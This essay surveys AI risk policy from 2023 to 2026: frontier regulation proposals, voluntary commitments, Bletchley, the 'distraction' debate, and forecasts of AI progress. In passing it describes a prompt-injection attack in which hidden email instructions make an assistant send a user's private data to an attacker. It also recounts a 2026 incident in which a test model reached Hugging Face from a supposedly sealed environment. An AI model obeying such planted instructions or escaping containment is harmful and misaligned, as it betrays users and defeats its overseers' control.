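| Short-term | Present already, or imminent | Bias, loss of privacy, copyright disputes, false answers, misinformation |
| Medium-term | In two to three years | Large-scale destruction through misuse of AI, especially in biology; shifts in power between nations |
| Long-term | No date | Autonomous systems that people cannot control, up to a threat to humanity as a whole |

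Amodei acknowledged that some concerns, such as the effect on jobs, do not fit in one category and would probably take a different form in each period. He asked senators to concentrate on the middle category, which he described as the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). He thought long-term risks were real but too abstract to legislate against directly, and that it might be best to approach them by dealing with nearer dangers as practice. In 2018, Baum had made a similar argument about near-term rules.

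The forecast on biology came from a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and the researchers tested whether AI models could supply it. The models filled in some of the steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei said a straightforward extrapolation implied a substantial risk that, without safeguards, models would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years. He described the results only in outline and offered senators a private briefing. Withholding the details was sensible given the subject, but it meant outside scientists could not check the extrapolation.

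The two to three years Amodei forecast ended between July 2025 and July 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out, based on its tests, that the model would give substantial help to someone with basic scientific training who wanted to make such a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers took extra precautions that year for the same reason. The timing is close to Amodei's forecast, but he had warned that models might supply every missing piece, while the developers established only that they could not rule out serious help. Nobody has a good measure of how much a lack of materials and laboratory skill still hinders an attacker.

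Amodei said in June 2026 that serious cyberattack had come first, though in 2023 he had mentioned it only as one of several areas where similar misuse might be possible. His testimony was therefore roughly right about when AI misuse would become a pressing national security problem, but less accurate about which kind would come first.

### Amodei's remedies

Amodei recommended three policies. The US should keep hostile states and criminals from obtaining any part of the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers. New and more powerful models should have to pass safety tests during development and before release. Because the science of testing was at an early stage, the government should also pay for research on it, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that specializes in measurement.

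The proposed tests come closer to governing present and future risks together than anything Altman had suggested. National security risks would have priority, but Amodei said the same tests could also cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright, as well as an AI system's ability to escape control. He presented this wider coverage as optional, and the tests for bias would presumably be dropped first if money or time ran short.

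He also told the senators that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He suggested that legislation could require all models to pass such tests before deployment. This is hard to reconcile with his later argument that 2023 and 2024 were too early for binding rules. His remarks on the immaturity of testing anticipated that argument, but in July 2023 he had concluded that the government should fund better tests and make them compulsory.

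### "Frontier AI Regulation"

Earlier that month, 24 authors had published the fullest policy version of these ideas, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and researchers from policy institutes. One of the six lead authors was Jess Whittlestone who, together with Prunkl, had argued against the labels "near-term" and "long-term". According to a note in the paper, not every author endorsed every claim, and their employers had not necessarily endorsed any.

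Anderljung and colleagues use "frontier AI" in a narrower sense than most later writers. They mean a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities that severely threaten public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to design a biological weapon. They did not think any model in use in 2023 had reached that level. Because the definition includes models that "could" have such abilities, a regulator using it can act before anyone has demonstrated the danger.

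They identify three problems that make such models hard to regulate. The first is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, but the problem would exist without them, because users also find new abilities after release by connecting a model to other software or asking it to reason step by step.

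A deployed model is also hard to keep safe. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways round the refusals. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant reading it send the user's private data to the attacker. Developers can't simply remove the dangerous skills, because a model that writes good advertising copy can also write good propaganda.

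Models also spread beyond the companies that build them. The most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023, but far less to run. Meta gave approved researchers access to its language model LLaMA in February 2023, and within a week people had posted its weights, the numbers that make up the model, on public websites. Other developers often matched a new system within a year or two without copying it.

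The problems are worse in combination. Suppose a company tests a model, finds nothing alarming and publishes the weights. Six months later a user discovers that the model, when connected to laboratory software, can plan how to produce a pathogen. The company can no longer add a safeguard or withdraw the model, and the people most likely to misuse it are unlikely to obey a regulator. Rules that cover only hospitals, banks and other sensitive users would not help, so Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulation has to begin while a developer is still building the model.

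#### Standards, visibility and compliance

The regulatory system they propose has three parts. Experts from industry, universities and civil society would develop safety standards and keep revising them. Regulators would learn about AI development through compulsory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. To ensure compliance, governments could start with voluntary certification, move on to an authority that can impose fines, and in the most serious cases require a licence.

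A licence could be required only for deployment, as with new medicines, or for development too. Anderljung and colleagues cited experimental aircraft as a precedent for licensing development, because US builders need a special certificate even to test one. They thought licensing was justified only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods seemed inadequate, and that it might be excessive for the models of 2023.

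Their suggested standards include a risk assessment before release, scrutiny by outside experts, and a lighter reassessment perhaps every three months. The assessment would determine what the developer could do next:

| Result of the assessment | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but real uncertainty | An assistant that understands scientific papers but has no new ideas | Careful monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on who receives the weights |
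| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps to design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Safeguards such as identity checks on customers |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot control | An assistant that designs a pandemic pathogen and orders its manufacture | No deployment, and possibly deletion |

These conditional rules partly answer the complaint that nobody can regulate an unknown technology. A legislature does not need to know when the last kind of model will arrive to decide what should happen if it does. But the rules depend on the assessment, and Anderljung and colleagues admit that existing tests were at an early stage.

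They had similar doubts about deciding which models to assess. A possible starting point was a compute threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the figure President Biden's executive order on AI adopted for reporting duties in October 2023. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computation, so models below a fixed threshold can become more dangerous over time. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold over time according to a formula.

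The paper goes further than OpenAI's post on present harm but doesn't offer a plan. It calls for urgent action on the risks of current systems and describes frontier regulation as one part of a wider set of policies. It also says that better standards and more visibility would help with existing models. This supports the idea that governments can use the same institutions for present and future risks, but only for two of the three building blocks. The third, licensing, has no obvious use against a biased hiring program that thousands of firms could build cheaply.

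The paper already includes several warnings that critics later raised. Premature rules could lock in bad practices, licensing could concentrate power in a few companies, and regulators who depended on industry for expertise might come to favour it. It recommends seeking detailed advice from universities and civil society before putting any of its proposals into effect.

### The White House commitments

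Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House on 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei testified. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight promises from companies, several of which cover present harms. Companies would have models tested for bias and discrimination, as well as for whether they can help with weapons or copy themselves. They would also report on fairness, research privacy, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images.

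However, the scope clause limited promises about particular models to those more powerful overall than any already released, which excluded GPT-4. If a bank used GPT-4 to screen loan applicants in August 2023, OpenAI had not promised the White House that it would test that model for bias. Tim Fist noted in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the promises seemed to exclude narrower systems too. Fist, who also co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation", thought those systems needed regulation but that too many firms could build them for voluntary promises to work. The promise to prioritize research on bias and privacy applied regardless of the model, but it was the vaguest.

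The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed scope for the companies that signed in September, covering models more powerful than the signing company's own best. This included new models from firms well behind the frontier, but still excluded every model already on sale.

EPIC, a privacy group, observed that the White House had given no method for holding the companies to their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues later divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

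These scores measure public evidence of compliance, so a company that guarded its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero. Companies' silence is easiest to excuse on security. The study shows only that, 17 months later, the public could not tell whether the companies had kept their promises.

The commitments produced some of the coordination that OpenAI's leaders had wanted, but in a much weaker form. Less than a week after the announcement, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that leading developers were setting up the Frontier Model Forum to share safety tests and good practice. The forum had no power to limit any developer's progress.

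### The Bletchley Declaration

The British government invited other governments and AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, agreed on a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

One paragraph of the declaration deals with risks in daily life. In it, the signatories called fairness, privacy, bias and human rights "critically important" and welcomed other international bodies' work on these issues. They then warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They set themselves an agenda only for these frontier risks. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of them, develop policies in each country, including tools for safety testing, and support an international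 research network on frontier safety.

This division of labour had some justification, since existing bodies already worked on privacy and discrimination, while hardly any government could test a frontier model. But it meant that governments acknowledged present harms at Bletchley and created new institutions only for risks from future capabilities.

On the second day, a smaller group, without China, agreed on plans for testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk's xAI would collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The tests were to cover significant societal harms as well as national security, so they could in principle include checks for discrimination. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do the testing. Its first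 task was to prepare tests for the models due in 2024, but it had no legal power to make companies hand over their models.

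## The objection that talk of future danger distracts from present harm

Governments at Bletchley acknowledged the harms AI was already causing, but set up new institutions to deal with future dangers. Critics had been objecting to these priorities since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed it within days.

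The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter dwelt on imaginary "digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They did want regulation, and they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for machine-made media. They also asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's four authors, who called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

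An editorial in *Nature* brought the objection to a wider scientific readership that June. As quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, it compared warnings of doom to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Hanna and Bender made a similar case in their *Scientific American* article, *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*.

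The objection resurfaced in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic, writing that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and several chief executives then called for slower development. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) wrote that whatever the executives believed, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid addressing known harms. Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

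In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) thought Coxon was sincere but worried that claims like Coxon's could obscure present dangers, whether or not anyone intended it. In October, Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* added that society had let the AI industry set the terms of the debate. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) treats the warnings as advertising, a separate accusation that needs evidence about the companies' interests.

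Critics point to many present harms. Gebru and colleagues mention workers traumatized by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies take for profit, and immigrants who face "digital border walls". Ball adds fraud, sexual images of children and deepfakes that undermine elections. Lennard is more concerned with surveillance, war and data centres. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, mentions companies that use automation to make health care harder to get. According to Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), exaggerating what AI can do also causes harm, because it has encouraged people to use unready systems in hospitals and in war.

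Few people on the other side deny that these harms exist. They deny that talk of future danger makes them worse.

### Four claims in one objection

"Distraction" can refer to at least four different effects, and each calls for its own evidence:

| What talk of future danger is supposed to do | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Reduce public concern about present harm | Experiments that show some people warnings of catastrophe and compare their worries with other people's |
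| Draw away money and researchers | Yearly totals for both fields, and records of funders or scientists who switched |
| Take up space on the legislative agenda | Counts of bills and laws by type of harm, before and after the warnings of 2023 |
| Shift blame away from what firms do now | Experiments that describe one incident in different words and ask who is at fault |

One of these effects can occur without the others. For example, voters might worry about fraud as much as ever while a legislative committee spends its only available month on superintelligence.

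The objection is that warnings about future danger draw attention away from present harms, so the comparison has to be with what would have happened without the warnings. Showing that present harms receive too little attention is also not enough, because they may well have received too little before 2023, for reasons such as industry lobbying or a lack of expertise in government.

### Public concern

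The best evidence on the first claim comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not quietly drop the ones that failed.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

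The warnings had an effect. People who read about existential threats became more inclined to think AI could cause them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction objection is right about public concern, the same headlines should also have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. They changed those ratings as follows, compared with the control group:

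| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study (June 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant (February 2024) | +0.12, not significant |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant (May 2024) | +0.07, not significant |
| How large their impact would be (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline (May 2024) | +0.11, not significant |

The table gives significance after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many would probably produce a few false positives by chance.

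Only one of these six results suggests distraction. In May 2024, people who had read about extinction thought the impact of immediate harms would be somewhat smaller, but the result narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the June study, more people answered the same question, and each rated every statement instead of one picked at random. The drop did not reappear, and the published figures imply that any real drop was probably smaller than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

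This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that a frightening headline displaces people's concern about present harms. But the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples only for ideology and gender. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a much weaker exposure than three years of news coverage. No other team seems to have published a replication.

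Another limitation is that participants can rate both kinds of danger nine out of ten, whereas a newspaper editor with one front page has to choose between them. The first two studies also asked for rankings, but the published test of distraction uses the ratings. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes put the finding more carefully than the paper's title does, saying that people can discuss distant dangers without automatically becoming less alert to current ones.

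Warnings of extinction could also displace more effective messages, even if they make no one less concerned about present harm. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They concluded that concern about AI rises when messages are about something close to home, such as losing a job, damage to relationships or poor mental health, and that campaigns built on extinction had not produced lasting public action. The researchers work for organizations that try to influence opinion on AI and other subjects, so they have a practical interest in the answer. If they are right, an hour of television about extinction takes up time in which a report on jobs could have had more effect. The experiments in Zurich could not have detected this displacement.

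Specialists do not divide neatly into those who worry about present harm and those who worry about future danger. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked 272 experts in late 2025 to pick the three areas of risk that most concerned them for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them. Next were the centralization of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities in AI systems (21.6% each). The centralization of power is also on Gebru and colleagues' list from 2023, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted licensing for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

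### Money and researchers

A trade-off between addressing present harms and future dangers is more likely in budgets, since a grant can be spent only once. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, report the computer scientist Mark Riedl's view that research funding and attention are limited, which seems to mean that people have to choose carefully which risks to worry about.

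The evidence is thin and mostly counts against displacement. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that organizations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding after extinction became a public topic. The Ford Foundation, for example, gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. It also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Gebru and Hanna work, $1 million over three years in 2021 and later $1.1 million over two years. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American philanthropic foundations announced plans to spend more than $200 million on AI's current harms, though they set no timetable.

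These grants make a sudden collapse in funding for work on present harm look unlikely, but they are weak evidence for anything more. They came from a few donors three years ago, they don't include government research budgets, and nobody knows what the donors would have given without the extinction debate. A better test would total each field's income year by year under the same definitions, though some grants would be hard to classify. For example, a grant for research into why models give false answers could reasonably count towards either field.

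Whether funding for AI safety takes money from work on present harms also depends on who provides it. Someone who gives to AI safety out of fear of extinction would probably not have paid for audits of hiring software instead, so that money is mostly new. But when a government research council has a fixed budget for "AI risk", each project it funds on loss of control leaves less money for other work. Riedl's worry therefore applies more to public money than to private gifts.

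Lennard also complains that the people who profit from investment in AI safety are likely to be the same ones who profit from AI. That may be true of safety teams inside the large companies. But this complaint is about who receives the money, and safety spending could draw funds from work on present harm even if all of it went to universities.

The studies of the split between AI safety and AI ethics weren't designed to test whether safety had recruited researchers who would otherwise have worked on bias. But many researchers have published work that spans both fields, which at least suggests that taking up one subject doesn't require giving up the other.

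### The legislative agenda

Some of the events of 2023 support the critics. OpenAI's leaders, the White House and the governments at Bletchley all aimed their new plans mainly at the most advanced models or at models not yet built. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms harder to see. The review describes the matter as contested. It treats the Zurich experiments as evidence about individuals, but notes that they do not show what happens to institutions, funding and regulators' attention.

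Counting what legislators write about is more informative than looking at a few prominent meetings. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 US federal documents on AI, including bills, laws, executive orders and agency guidance, whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The study recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned, and whether the document set out measures in any detail or gave the risk only a few sentences.

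| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 130 | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
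| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

One document can appear in several rows. The count also includes both proposals and laws in force, so it measures what federal authorities pay attention to, not how many laws protect people. A language model sorted the documents. MIT researchers who used it to classify about 1,000 documents on AI found that it tended to mark documents as covering a risk when they only used the language of governance.

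Fear of superintelligence does not seem to have taken over the federal agenda. There are 38 documents about AI systems pursuing their own goals, less than half as many as on discrimination and less than a quarter as many as on fraud. Dangerous capabilities come up more often, but still less than privacy, fraud or disinformation.

The critics are right that some present harms hardly appear in the documents. Only two documents set out detailed measures on environmental damage, which concerns Lennard, and only one does so on the concentration of power, which concerns Gebru. But loss of control cannot have displaced these subjects, because it is nearly as rare. Hung and colleagues suggest that legislators avoid such subjects because they raise questions about who should gain and who should lose, which are hard to agree on.

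The uneven coverage of sectors gives the critics more support. National security appears in 415 of the 684 documents, health care in 170 and finance in 93. The experts in the MIT study rated finance as extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet only a fifth of the documents on fraud mention finance. Critics could fairly call this a milder form of distraction, in which concern for state security outweighs concern for bank customers and patients. Hung and colleagues caution that general banking and medical law, which their count leaves out, may already cover part of the problem. Much of the security material also deals with existing threats, so it is hard to attribute the emphasis on security to talk of superintelligence.

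None of this tests the objection directly, because six-year totals can't show whether anything changed in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues rely on individual cases from after that date. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The critics have a better case about Bletchley, but Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit will naturally concentrate on global dangers. That is reasonable, but it assumes that somebody is dealing with the other harms at home.

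Bode doubts that anyone is addressing present harms, at least in the United States, and argues that doomsday coverage hides the fact that regulators meant to protect the public no longer function. This is partly an alternative to the distraction objection, because if agencies are weak after years of politicians and companies weakening them, present harms would go unaddressed even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. A federal ban on state AI laws, which some in Congress have proposed, would have a similar effect for separate reasons.

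### Blame

Gebru and colleagues argued that talk of powerful digital minds does damage by hiding the people who build and sell AI systems. They wrote that accountability "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". Unlike the other claims, this one could be true even if the public, funders and legislators all gave present harms plenty of attention, because they might notice the harm and still fail to hold anyone responsible.

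Ball gives an example from 2026, when OpenAI meant to test a model in a sealed environment but the model found a way to reach Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share models and data. Many news reports said the model had "gone rogue". Ball prefers the account of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that the usual safeguards against hacking were off, that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and that the operators could have shut it down at any time if they had been paying attention.

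The two accounts are compatible. Someone who fears loss of control might answer that it would probably begin with inattentive staff and a forgotten network connection. But the story about a rogue machine suggests research on controlling machines, while the story about careless engineers suggests a security inspection and perhaps a fine.

The least tested part of the objection is the claim that wording changes whom people hold responsible. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across their studies, including support for AI regulation and willingness to sign a petition, but they did not ask who was to blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* raises the possibility that humanlike descriptions of AI make speculative dangers more vivid, but says that their causal role needs further research. Researchers could test the effect of wording on blame cheaply by giving two groups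 the facts of the Hugging Face incident, telling one that the model "escaped" and the other that OpenAI failed to contain it, and asking both what penalty the company should face.

The result may well be mixed. Warnings about the future can also direct blame at companies, as Coxon's did when he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. And talk of present harm can obscure who is responsible, just as talk of rogue machines can. A newspaper that writes "the algorithm rejected her application" leaves out the bank that bought the software and decided to rely on it.

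### Whether the two concerns have to compete

Most versions of the objection assume that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into premises to see how much it depends on this assumption. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, allows companies to frame discussion around the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harm. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

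They find most of the links weak. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives are prominent in debates over AI policy, as they were in debates over tobacco and energy, but there they played risks down. Stressing future danger to escape regulation today would also be risky for a company, because frightened legislators may regulate sooner.

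The paper's answer on how companies frame the debate is less convincing. As evidence that companies attend to immediate harm, it cites Google's chief executive, who in early 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable". An apology for an embarrassing product is weak evidence of what the industry asks of governments, and in 2023 the executives' most specific requests concerned future systems. It is also relevant that one of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

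Swoboda and colleagues grant that some trade-offs are real. A developer worried about bias might spend its safety budget on removing prejudice from the training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

Sætra and Danaher apply risk management to the dispute, using the methods by which companies and governments handle many dangers at once. A risk manager estimates how likely each event is and how much damage it would do, then decides whether to tolerate the risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it. The manager should consider all the risks together and respond to each in proportion. On this approach, bias is very likely and extinction is unlikely but far worse, so the manager should consider both, though they need not receive equal effort. A government could even acknowledge the risk of extinction and choose to tolerate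 it for now.

They illustrate this with a chemical company that pollutes the land around its plant and also depends on large carbon emissions, which threaten its long-term future. One executive raises the spills at a meeting and another raises the emissions. Competent managers would act on both, and nobody would accuse the second executive of distracting from the spills.

The comparison depends on the company having a single board that controls both budgets and can settle disputes between departments. AI policy has no such board. Campaigners, companies and researchers compete for the attention of the same few legislators, and a side that gets a meeting has no duty to mention the other side's concerns.

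Sætra and Danaher also recognize that some critics would refuse to take part. They distinguish evaluating a particular risk from the politics of risk, meaning the consequences of discussing it at all. For critics such as Gebru and Bender, who see longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions) as a dangerous ideology, merely putting extinction on the chart gives it undeserved legitimacy. Better risk estimates won't resolve that disagreement. Sætra and Danaher expect at most a truce on a few shared measures, such as audits of algorithms.

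People also disagree about how much evidence a danger needs before anyone should take it seriously. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, but Ball thinks that figure has no basis.

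Price had already answered a similar complaint by arguing that estimates of new risks are often imprecise and rest on expert judgement, but decision-makers have nothing better to use. An estimate without a published method is poor evidence that the danger is as high as 10%, but a critic who wants to dismiss it by Price's standard would have to show that the chance is below one in millions, which is at least as hard as justifying the estimate. Still, Price's principle establishes only that the danger deserves some attention, not how much attention should go to fraud or biased hiring in the meantime.

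Urgent and distant threats do not always compete. In climate policy, cutting emissions helps with both today's heatwaves and coastal flooding decades from now, because they have the same main cause. But campaigners for wildlife and habitats sometimes complain that climate change takes all the attention. AI resembles the climate case only in part, because some measures address both present and future harms and others do not. Outside testing can look for both bias and dangerous abilities, but storing model weights securely does not help someone refused a loan by a faulty program.

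Public health is a closer match because its urgent and distant threats often need separate work. When Ebola reached Nigeria in 2014, officials contained the outbreak within months, using staff and an emergency centre from the polio campaign. During the COVID-19 pandemic, routine childhood vaccination fell in many countries as overstretched health services put other work aside. An institution needs spare capacity to take on a new threat without neglecting an old one, so the number of trained staff at a new AI office may matter more than which danger it was founded to address.

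### Fearing the technology and distrusting the companies

Several groups accept both concerns and reject the companies' authority over either. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that has campaigned against AI in surveillance and warfare, published its response, *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*, on 14 September 2026, the same day as Lennard's article. In it, the group's director, Evan Greer, said that people could not trust the industry to regulate itself, but should take its leaders seriously when they called their technology dangerous. Greer wanted Congress to take advice from independent experts and the communities most affected, and to write strict rules that would hold companies accountable for harm they had already done and prevent more.

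This position does not depend on the executives' motives. The danger calls for regulation if they were sincere, and even if they were advertising, they have given legislators a reason to ask hard questions. Campaigners against surveillance can also use the occasion, as Fight for the Future did. Its example is a small piece of evidence that warnings about the future can sometimes draw attention to present harm.

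AlgorithmWatch took a similar view in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), which objects to extreme optimism as well as extreme pessimism and calls for the debate to return to who answers for AI systems. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, but argues that people who fear one should talk about present harms too.

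People who accept both present and future concerns still have to choose which laws to support. Greer opposes any policy that would undermine open-source models or entrench the largest firms, and some proposed measures against future danger would do one or the other. A group with these views could support incident reports, outside testing and liability for damage, but would find it much harder to support requiring a licence to train large models or banning the publication of their weights.

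## When to regulate if nobody knows when the danger will arrive

Supporters of incident reports, outside testing or licences also have to say when each requirement should begin. Legislators can base rules for hiring software on harm that has already happened. For systems that don't exist yet, they have only forecasts and measurements of how fast AI is improving, and must judge how far to trust either.

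### Forecasts and their record

In the largest surveys, Katja Grace and colleagues asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the combined answers of 352 researchers gave an even chance by 2061, and a second survey in 2022 gave 2060. In late 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the combined answers of 2,778 researchers gave 2047, which was 13 years earlier than the estimate from little more than a year before.

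Those answers are now three years old, and they were unreliable even then. Grace and colleagues asked some of the same researchers when machines would be able to take over every occupation. This is nearly the same question, since occupations are made up of tasks, but the combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer about tasks. A legislature can't choose a target year from an estimate that depends so much on wording. The answers do suggest that many dates are plausible, and the 2023 respondents put a 10% chance on machines doing every task by 2027.

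The company leaders' forecasts have missed in both directions. Altman's timeline shortened from "decades" in 2015 to a conceivable ten years by 2023. Musk told the *New York Times* in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, which had not happened by July 2025. Amodei was right about the direction but too early. In March 2025 he expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. In June 2026, after both deadlines, he wrote that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies.

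Amodei has been less consistent about "powerful AI", his term for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. In October 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) put it perhaps one to two years away, and that June he thought another year or two of the current trend would probably be enough. His earliest date has moved later, although AI systems now meet parts of his definition, such as proving unsolved theorems. He also says that powerful AI could be considerably further off, so his forecast is almost impossible to refute.

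### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, produces the best-known measurements of progress. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives an AI model each task six times and fits a curve relating the human time to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% chance of success.

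A two-hour horizon therefore means that a model should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work unattended for two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

Time horizons used to double about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, said growth had risen from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not come by November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

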